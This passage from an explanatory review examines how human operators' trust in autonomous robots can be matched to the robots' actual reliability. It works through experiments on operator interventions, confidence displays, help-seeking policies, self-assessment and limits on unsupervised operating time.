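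The operators' comments are better evidence of under-trust because they concern what the operators believed. But nobody recorded their estimates before the missions, and both men came from the team whose system was being tested, so they may have been inclined to praise it. Their new confidence could also be too high. On their own, the robots had three safety events in about nine hours of combined running time, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one event an hour to one every 15 hours.

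Operators took over several times for reasons other than distrust. They steered by hand to save time, since a person could drive faster than the robot's planner allowed. One mentioned "panic" as time ran out. Another said he had wanted to intervene more on a day when robot troubles had put him in a bad mood.

Both operators also rated the missions they controlled as significantly more demanding, including those in which the robots alone did just as well. In the three tied pairs, the teams with an operator found no more items than the robots alone. In one of these pairs, the team with an operator reached 15 items eleven and a half minutes sooner, but in another, the robots alone found all 16 items four minutes sooner.

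### Novices in a simulated tunnel

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied when people intervene. They had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Participants could help once in each tunnel by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to.

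Each participant watched the same recording, which stopped when they stepped in. The researchers later ran the simulation forward from that moment to see how much ground the robot would have covered. They also ran it with no help, to compare with how the robot would have done on its own, which can't be observed after an ordinary takeover.

Each tunnel contained a planned failure, such as a dead end or a slope where the robot got stuck. The researchers set the baseline for a timely intervention at ten seconds after the robot got stuck, based on the scenario designer's judgement. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. Experienced participants stepped in closer to the planned failure, and some said they had given the robot time to recover on its own.

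An intervention before the baseline isn't necessarily too early. An operator who sees the robot heading for a dead end and redirects it saves the time it would have spent there. But the recordings also included earlier delays that the robot recovered from by itself, and stepping in during one of those could waste the operator's only intervention.

The area covered is therefore a better measure than time. The robot covered more ground with help from the experienced and intermediate groups than it did alone, but help from novices did not significantly increase the area covered, and some novices' interventions reduced it.

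Stepping in early may explain only part of that result. Novices also chose worse points, and in one tunnel they directed the robot into a narrow passage where it had trouble. The researchers could separate the two causes in the same simulator by giving the robot an experienced operator's point at the time a novice stepped in.

In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its planned failure came near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this mistake. The robot's better performance alone is the study's clearest sign that people stepped in when they should have waited, and not only novices did so.

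Even so, the experiment may have encouraged people to act. The statistics imply that 108 intervention times were recorded, four for each of the 27 participants, so apparently everyone intervened in every mission. People who know they are in a study of interventions, and who have one available, may want to use it.

The statistics probably also overstate how certain the difference in timing is. Jiang and colleagues report 96 error degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information there is for estimating random variation. That figure is 108 times minus the 12 combinations of three expertise levels and four tunnels, so it counts four times from one person as if they came from four people. A comparison of expertise levels should have only 24, which is the 27 participants minus the three levels.

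This matters if the same people tend to be early in every tunnel. The paper reports a probability of about 0.6% that a difference this large between the groups would arise by chance. If each person's times in different tunnels had a correlation of only 0.2, the correct figure would be about 5%, and with a correlation of 0.5 it would be about 14%. The novices may well have stepped in earlier, but with five experienced participants and this analysis, the evidence is much weaker than the 0.6% figure suggests.

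The researchers also didn't measure trust. A novice might step in early because they expect the robot to fail, because they can't tell a pause from a failure, or because they think they can do better. The last explanation has some support. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence in their interventions, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced participants (6.8) and well above the intermediate group (4.2). People who overestimate how much they can help will step in too soon even if they judge the robot correctly.

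### Delay and lost contact

An operator's trust also depends on the link to the robot. In interviews published in 2023, 13 experts who control robot arms remotely explained what makes them trust their machines. Four worked in nuclear maintenance and decommissioning, three under water, three in bomb disposal and three as surgeons.

The nuclear operators and surgeons noticed no delay in their controls and regarded near-instant response as essential. Some said they would refuse to use their system if it had a delay, because they couldn't be confident that it would behave as expected. One nuclear operator sometimes moved an arm using a computer model of the scene that could lag by a fifth of a second. Operators used this model only for large movements through empty space, and they stayed ready to press the emergency stop.

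Operators who had worked with longer delays were more willing to accept them. A fault had left one underwater operator's team with a two-second delay, but after some practice they could still replace components and join connectors. Bomb-disposal operators accepted a delay of about a second when they needed a wireless link. One explained that with such a delay, the robot's grip on a car door could slip before the operator saw it, so his team fixed a crowbar to the robot and hooked the door open.

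This difference doesn't prove that the nuclear operators under-trusted delayed controls. They had hardly any experience of them, so they may have underestimated how well people adapt to them. But the underwater operators also said that most mistakes would damage only their own vehicle, while a mistake inside a reactor can do far more harm. The interviews recorded opinions and didn't measure anyone's trust before and after a change in delay, so they can't show how much of the refusal came from inexperience and how much from the greater danger.

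The nuclear operators were happy to let an arm make pre-programmed movements between tasks if a second person had checked the movements beforehand. They wanted control back when the arm touched something, for example to feel whether a nut had gone onto its thread properly. Their trust depended on what the arm was doing, which Lee and See call functional specificity. Except among the surgeons, the experts' most important condition for trust was a thorough engineering knowledge of what the system can and can't do.

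Losing contact altogether can lower trust even if the robot is working normally. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people, including a police officer and a firefighter, to search a floor of a former department store for imaginary gas leaks. Each worked with two small rovers, which experimenters secretly steered, and had to call one over to help inspect any damaged pipe. For half the participants, the rovers stopped responding to calls for three minutes but continued their own inspection route.

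Afterwards, these participants trusted the rovers significantly less than those whose communications had worked throughout. Their ratings of the rovers' integrity and teamwork also changed less favourably. Part of this was reasonable, since a robot that can't answer a call is less useful for a shared job. But a radio fault isn't evidence about a robot's integrity or its ability to search. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, suggests that people working in a different place from a robot may doubt its integrity when it declines a request.

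The operator of the inspection robot could make a similar mistake. Two hours without a request for help are a warning sign if the radio is working, but they aren't evidence of anything if the operator knows it is down, because no request could get through. An operator who went in to rescue the robot because of that silence would usually find it working.

### When caution is justified

An operator who steps in early may have good reasons. Suppose the inspection robot hesitates at the top of a staircase. It has a 4% chance of falling if left alone. Taking over uses 5 minutes of the operator's time and reduces that chance to 1%. This is worthwhile only if a fall would be as bad as losing more than about 167 minutes of the operator's time, because only then is a 3-percentage-point reduction in risk worth more than 5 minutes.

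A second operator under-trusts the robot and believes it has a 20% chance of falling, so taking over seems worthwhile to them for any loss above about 26 minutes.

| Loss from a fall | Operator who believes 4% | Operator who believes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| 60 minutes | Leaves it alone | Takes over |
| 500 minutes | Takes over | Takes over |

The mistaken belief changes what the operator does only in the middle row. If a fall means losing the robot for good, both operators take over, so we can't tell from their behaviour which one under-trusts the robot. We would have to ask them how often they expect it to fall, just as researchers have asked people how long they expect a robot to work alone.

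The Brisbane robots couldn't stand up after a fall. At the test site, staff could pick them up after the mission, but in a collapsed building they might be out of reach. One operator also said that he left worries about the robots' safety to the staff who followed them. Operators who left these robots alone in Brisbane would therefore have reason to step in sooner at a real disaster, even if they trusted the robots just as much.

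High stakes justify a takeover only if the operator is less likely than the robot to cause the accident. If a two-second delay raises the operator's chance of tipping the robot over to 6%, and the robot's own chance is lower, taking over is the worse choice however valuable the robot is. The operators in the cave run may have been in this position when they took over and rolled the robots over. A delay should make people more reluctant to take over from a robot that can act for itself, but it could easily make them quicker to step in if it makes them anxious. The experts in the interviews mostly couldn't leave the robot to act alone, because their robot arms needed a person's commands for the delicate work.

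Fear of blame can also make an operator step in when waiting would be better for the site. Suppose a fall delays the site by 100 minutes. Leaving the robot alone then causes an average delay of 4 minutes, and taking over causes 6, so the operator should leave it alone. But if the operator expects blame for a fall only when they did nothing, and dreads that blame as much as another 100-minute delay, leaving the robot alone is as bad for them as an 8-minute delay. They will take over even though their view of the robot is accurate. A clear rule about who is responsible might change this.

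Organizations face similar choices. In 2022, Frering, Eder and colleagues wrote in *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* that fully autonomous robots were technically infeasible at the time and unacceptable to emergency forces. If they were right about the technology, the forces' reluctance was well calibrated.

Britain's nuclear industry is a more mixed example. Luckcuck's *Workshop Report* describes a meeting in April 2019 between nuclear operators, robotics firms, academics and the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Participants worried about having to send people in after a broken robot, and about the robot itself becoming radioactive waste. Most nuclear operators made no safety claims for software and assumed it would fail.

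That assumption is not necessarily under-trust. By the rule of three, showing that a program fails dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without such a failure, or nearly three and a half years of continuous running. Until that evidence exists, or there is another way to verify the program, it makes sense to rely on a physical barrier or a switch that cuts the power. But Luckcuck also reports a perception in the industry that all autonomy is unsafe. Someone who holds that view will reject robots whatever their record, and so will under-trust any that are reliable enough for their job.

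Beliefs about other people made the problem worse. According to the same report, some people believed that nuclear operators didn't want autonomy and that the regulator wouldn't readily permit it. The resulting stand-off seemed to have held back even partly autonomous systems until shortly before the meeting. A company might judge a robot correctly and still not develop it because it expects the regulator to refuse. Less than five years later, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which had presented one of the workshop's case studies, let a robot walk inspection rounds at the Joint European Torus.

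## Methods for bringing trust into line with reliability

A study that reports only a rise in trust doesn't show whether people's beliefs about the robot became more accurate. Suppose the example robot has a serious fault every 20 hours, but one operator expects one every 5 hours and another expects one every 80. A method that quadruples both estimates would correct the first but raise the second to 320 hours.

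### Training that includes failures

One way to prepare operators is to have the automation fail during training. In the 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey mentioned earlier, people who had experienced failures in training checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested the same approach with missed alarms. In the experiment, 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults in training.

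In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then raised no alarm for the tenth. Of the people who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked this fault until the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The second group had also looked up more readings while everything seemed normal, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

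The two groups did about equally well at the next missed alarm (22% of the first and 18% of the second overlooked it), so the first group apparently learned as much from one real failure as the second had from the training. On a hazardous site, that first failure might mean losing the robot, which is a good reason to stage it in a simulator.

Missed alarms in training didn't make people check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, about three quarters of participants followed it, and a fifth of those who followed it had looked up everything they needed to see that it was wrong. Bahner and colleagues also report that, in an earlier study, wrong diagnoses in training didn't change people's monitoring for missed alarms. Practice with jammed tracks therefore probably won't prepare the inspection robot's operator for a radiation meter that is stuck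 at a normal reading.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training can't prevent automation bias, which includes overlooking problems that an aid misses and following its wrong advice. The drop from 80% to 18% suggests that training can at least reduce how often people overlook such problems, although the experiment was small.

Training could also make operators too suspicious. The students' suspicion was justified, because the aid missed two of the 14 faults in the test. But someone who sees the inspection robot jam twice in a one-hour exercise may come to expect a jam every half hour. They would then look every 19 minutes, according to the checking formula, and lose 3.2 minutes per hour instead of 1.0. Trainers who stage failures should also tell operators how rare real failures are.

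### Watching the robot work alone

An operator who always steps in to help a robot could instead watch it finish on its own. One of the Brisbane operators had a higher opinion of the robots after doing this, but nobody measured whether his new opinion was more accurate.

A modest number of trials can correct a large error. For example, an operator might believe that a robot has a 20% chance of falling each time it climbs a staircase, when the true figure is 4%. If the operator were right, the robot would have a 3.5% chance of completing 15 climbs without a fall, compared with 54% at the true rate. Fifteen climbs without a fall are therefore good evidence against the operator's estimate, but they provide almost no evidence about a fault that occurs once in 1,000 climbs.

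The operator must also be able to see whether the robot succeeded. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people each rated 15 predictions by an AI system that classified skin lesions, without learning which were correct. Their ratings didn't become better calibrated as they went on. Someone who watches an inspection robot complete its route learns that it can climb the stairs, but not whether it passed a leak without reporting it.

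### Robots that state their confidence or limits

A robot could tell the operator how likely it is to succeed. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how people without robotics training use this information. They recruited 112 people online, excluded 11, and had the rest judge robots on 16 household tasks, such as moving a banana from a stove to a sink. For each task, participants saw some combination of the robot's estimated success rate, its record on a similar task, and descriptions of how it might fail, then watched a video of the attempt.

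Participants reported more trust and confidence when the success rate was higher, and valued the descriptions of failures. They were right to follow the estimates in this study because the estimates came from real test results. A robot's own estimate might be much less accurate, and even a real record can be short. In one of the study's examples, a robot succeeded in four out of five attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

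According to Jiang and colleagues, a 2022 study by Conlon and others found that novices ignored a robot's stated confidence, which contributed to problems with trust and performance. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir summarize their earlier work more favourably in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), writing that robots that reported their confidence before a task helped people make better choices about when to rely on them.

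The novices in the two studies may have differed because of what the researchers asked them to do. Sheidlower and colleagues had participants repeat the robot's estimate before each video and excluded people who consistently failed such checks, so the analysis would have left out anyone who ignored the figures throughout. A site could similarly have operators enter the robot's stated confidence before they choose how long to leave it.

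Telling people about a system's limits may have a smaller effect. The skin-lesion study compared five introductions to the AI system. One showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction. Only this introduction reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of individual cases. The set of cases people saw explained much more of the variation.

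In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested robots that explain failures before they happen. They showed 186 people videos of a robot trying to put a screw into a tray while an experimenter created problems, such as moving the bin of screws. In one version, the robot's software continuously checked the conditions the task depended on and announced which one had failed and what the robot would be unable to do as a result. In another, the robot explained only after an action had failed.

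In a study by LeMasurier and colleagues, people trusted a robot more when it explained a problem in advance. Some of that extra trust may be deserved, since a robot that detects a problem early can stop before making it worse. But the study's hypotheses were about how people perceived the robot and its explanations, not whether their trust matched its reliability.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also hand over a task when it is likely to fail or when the operator is likely to interrupt. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) designed a policy for this using a simulated grocery-picking task like the one described earlier. The robot succeeded at 97% of easy tasks and 75% of hard ones. The researchers used data from 33 students to fit a model in which a person's trust is either high or low. Trust cannot be observed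 directly, so the model estimates it from events such as successes, failures and interruptions.

On hard tasks, according to the model's estimates, people let the robot continue 94% of the time when their trust is high and 43% when it is low. On easy tasks, they almost always let it continue. The table gives the estimated effect of each event on a hard task.

| Event on a hard task | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
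|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 100% | 64% |
| Robot fails | 67% | 12% |
| Robot asks for help | 100% | 13% |

The researchers then calculated when the robot should ask for help. A success scored 3 points, a request for help 1, an interruption by the person 0, and a failure −4. The best policy was never to ask on easy tasks, and to ask on hard ones unless the estimated chance that the person's trust was high was above about 73%.

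That chance starts at 82%, so the robot attempts its first hard task. If it fails, the estimate falls to 57%, and the robot asks for help with the next four hard tasks. As long as it doesn't fail at an easy task in the meantime, this raises the estimate to 75%, and the robot attempts the one after that.

This recovery depends on the 13% figure in the table, which has an estimated error of 17 percentage points, so requests for help may not restore trust at all. If they don't, the robot would return to hard tasks while its supervisor still distrusted it.

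In a second experiment, 18 people worked with both this robot and one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 without it. Average trust, measured by a questionnaire, was also higher, at 50.7 compared with 44.9.

The gain may not be as large elsewhere. The comparison robot never asked for help because the researchers estimated that attempting a hard task was worth 1.02 points, compared with 1 point for asking. If people had interrupted 21% of its hard attempts instead of 18%, it would have asked every time by the same calculation. Under the researchers' estimates, the robot that never asked would average about 76 points and no policy would average more than about 79, so the estimates explain only a small part of the 15-point gap. The new participants may have interrupted more often than the first group, or chance may have favored one robot.

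More trust was probably an improvement in this experiment. Letting the robot attempt a hard task earned 1.25 points on average, while interrupting earned nothing, so people should have let it continue unless they could see a failure coming. If its success rate had been below 57%, relying on it would have lost points, and more trust would have lowered scores. Mangalindan and colleagues compared their model's estimates with people's trust ratings, but didn't test whether those ratings matched the robot's reliability.

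### Self-assessment instead of fixed checks

A supervisor who checks every two hours may find a robot that has been stuck for most of that time. Conlon and colleagues developed a method that checks for signs of trouble every second. Before a task, software simulates the drive several times to predict where the robot will be at each moment and how likely it is to arrive on time. During the drive, the software compares the robot's actual position with the predicted one.

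The comparison uses a surprise index, which is the probability that the robot would be at least as far from its predicted position as it was observed to be. For example, if the predictions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre, the index is 0.32 for a robot one metre off and 0.05 for a robot two metres off. If the index falls below a chosen threshold, the software runs ten new simulations and sends the operator an updated estimate of the robot's chance of success.

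Each comparison took 0.003 seconds, while a full reassessment took about 46 seconds. In simulated drives, the index averaged 0.88 when the software had information about an area that slowed the robot, 0.16 when it didn't, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the route. A higher threshold made the estimates more accurate but used more computing time, because it triggered more reassessments.

Comparing the robot's actual position with its predicted one could reveal faults that the example robot can't currently report, such as a jammed track, which soon makes it fall behind. If the operator received warnings of 90% of serious faults, unreported ones would occur about once in 200 hours instead of once in 20. The best interval between scheduled checks would rise from 2 hours to about 6 hours 20 minutes. The time lost to checks and unreported faults would fall from 1.0 to 0.3 minutes per hour,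 although answering the warnings would use some of the time saved.

The method could also correct under-trust, since a reassessment can show that the robot's chances of success have improved. Conlon and colleagues tested the software in simulation and on a real wheeled robot, but included only a small demonstration with a human supervisor, so it is unclear how closely operators' trust would follow the updated estimates.

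### Extending the time alone

If a single fault could destroy the robot before anyone noticed, the operator needs to limit how long it works alone, and can base that limit on the robot's record. By the rule of three, n fault-free hours put an upper bound of 3/n on the hourly failure rate. At that rate, the chance of a fault in t hours alone is about 3t/n. Keeping this chance at 1% gives t = n/300.

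If one fault occurred during the n hours, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the robot can work alone for about n/470 hours.

| Hours of confirmed operation | Time alone after no faults | Time alone after one fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 300 | 1 hour | 38 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| 3,000 | 10 hours | 6 hours 20 minutes |

A robot that works eight-hour shifts needs 38 fault-free shifts to earn its first hour alone and 375 to earn ten hours.

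The 1% risk applies to each unsupervised period. If the robot's failure rate is at the upper limit, 100 such periods carry a 63% chance of at least one fault. A site that wants a 1% risk for a whole job has to apply the 1% limit to the robot's total unsupervised time.

Like the 12-minute limit calculated earlier, the rule is too strict for faults that do little harm.

Because fault rates depend on terrain, a site should count a robot's fault-free hours separately for each kind of ground. If the site allows one hour of unsupervised work for every 300 fault-free hours, a robot with 3,000 such hours on flat floors and 60 on stairs can work alone for 10 hours on the floors but only 12 minutes on the stairs.

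The count of hours restarts with each software update because the new version may contain a fault that the old one didn't have. If a robot works 30 eight-hour shifts between updates, its count reaches at most 240 hours on each version, and it is never allowed more than 48 minutes alone. The site may have to choose between frequent updates and long unsupervised intervals.

A repair should restart the count only if engineers have found and removed the cause of the fault. Otherwise, the site could keep restarting the count after bad results until it got a lucky run.

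### Evidence to gather before unattended operation

A site also has to establish which conditions the robot's record covers. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI*, a research proposal, recommends that any safety claim state the intended users, task and environment, what contact the robot may make, and any assumptions about training or protective equipment. For the inspection robot, the claim might cover trained operators and dry concrete floors, with no contact with pipes, so it would no longer apply if the basement flooded.

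The proposal also recommends checking the robot's confidence against actual outcomes. Suppose the robot is allowed to touch a pipe with a limited force, and its software predicts the margin by which the force will stay below that limit. If the prediction is a lower bound with 99% confidence, the actual margin should fall below it in no more than 1% of trials. The robot should act only if the predicted bound is above zero, and otherwise use a fallback its designers defined in advance, such as stopping. By the rule of three, showing that the bound fails no more than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure.

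Some trials should include sensor noise, blocked views and conditions missing from the robot's training data. They should also test whether the robot becomes less cautious once the uncertainty has passed, since a robot that keeps stopping for no reason would need constant visits.

Mathematical safety guarantees need the same scrutiny because they depend on the assumptions in their models. A proof that the robot will never hit a mapped pipe doesn't cover a pipe that is missing from the map. Under the proposal, designers would therefore specify how the robot will recover if those assumptions are wrong.

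A site that makes no safety claims for its software doesn't need proofs of the software's safety, but it has to rely on other safeguards, such as a physical barrier. Most of the British nuclear operators at a 2019 workshop made no such claims.

### Faults that the robot cannot report

The main objection to help requests and warnings is that they can fail too. Suppose the inspection robot's software detects 95% of serious faults, the radio delivers 95% of its warnings, and the operator notices 90% of those. The operator then learns of only 81% of serious faults through warnings. The best interval between scheduled checks is then about 4.6 hours, up from the original 2 hours but below the roughly 6.3 hours for a system that reports 90% of serious faults.

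False warnings make this worse. A system that compares positions every second makes 72,000 comparisons in 20 hours. If one in 10,000 wrongly produced a warning, the operator would receive about seven false warnings for every real fault and might start ignoring all warnings. Conlon and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because a surprising position first triggers new simulations, which may show that the robot's chance of success has hardly changed.

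Some faults corrupt the information a robot uses to assess itself. In Conlon and colleagues' laboratory, a camera system measured the real robot's position accurately. A robot without such cameras might estimate its position from how far its wheels have turned. If the wheels spin in mud, the estimate keeps matching the prediction, so the operator receives no warning. An alarm on the *Royal Majesty* had a similar problem because it compared two positions calculated from the same data.

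The software also monitors only the variables its designers chose. In these experiments, it monitored the robot's position, which wouldn't reveal a broken radiation meter. Jiang and colleagues conclude from their tunnel study that supervisors need to be able to step in on their own initiative as well as respond to requests for help.

Scheduled checks are still needed to find unreported faults, and they should use information that doesn't come from the system being checked. For example, a fixed camera could show whether the robot is moving, and a weak radiation source of known strength beside the route could show whether the robot's meter works.

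To choose the interval for these checks, the site needs to know what share of faults the robot fails to report. Staff could estimate this by staging faults, such as blocking a track or covering a sensor. If the robot reported all of 60 staged faults, the upper limit on the share it fails to report would be about 5%. The exercises would also give operators practice with failures. But staff can stage only the faults they have thought of, so the robot still needs a limit on its total time alone where an unforeseen fault could do serious harm.
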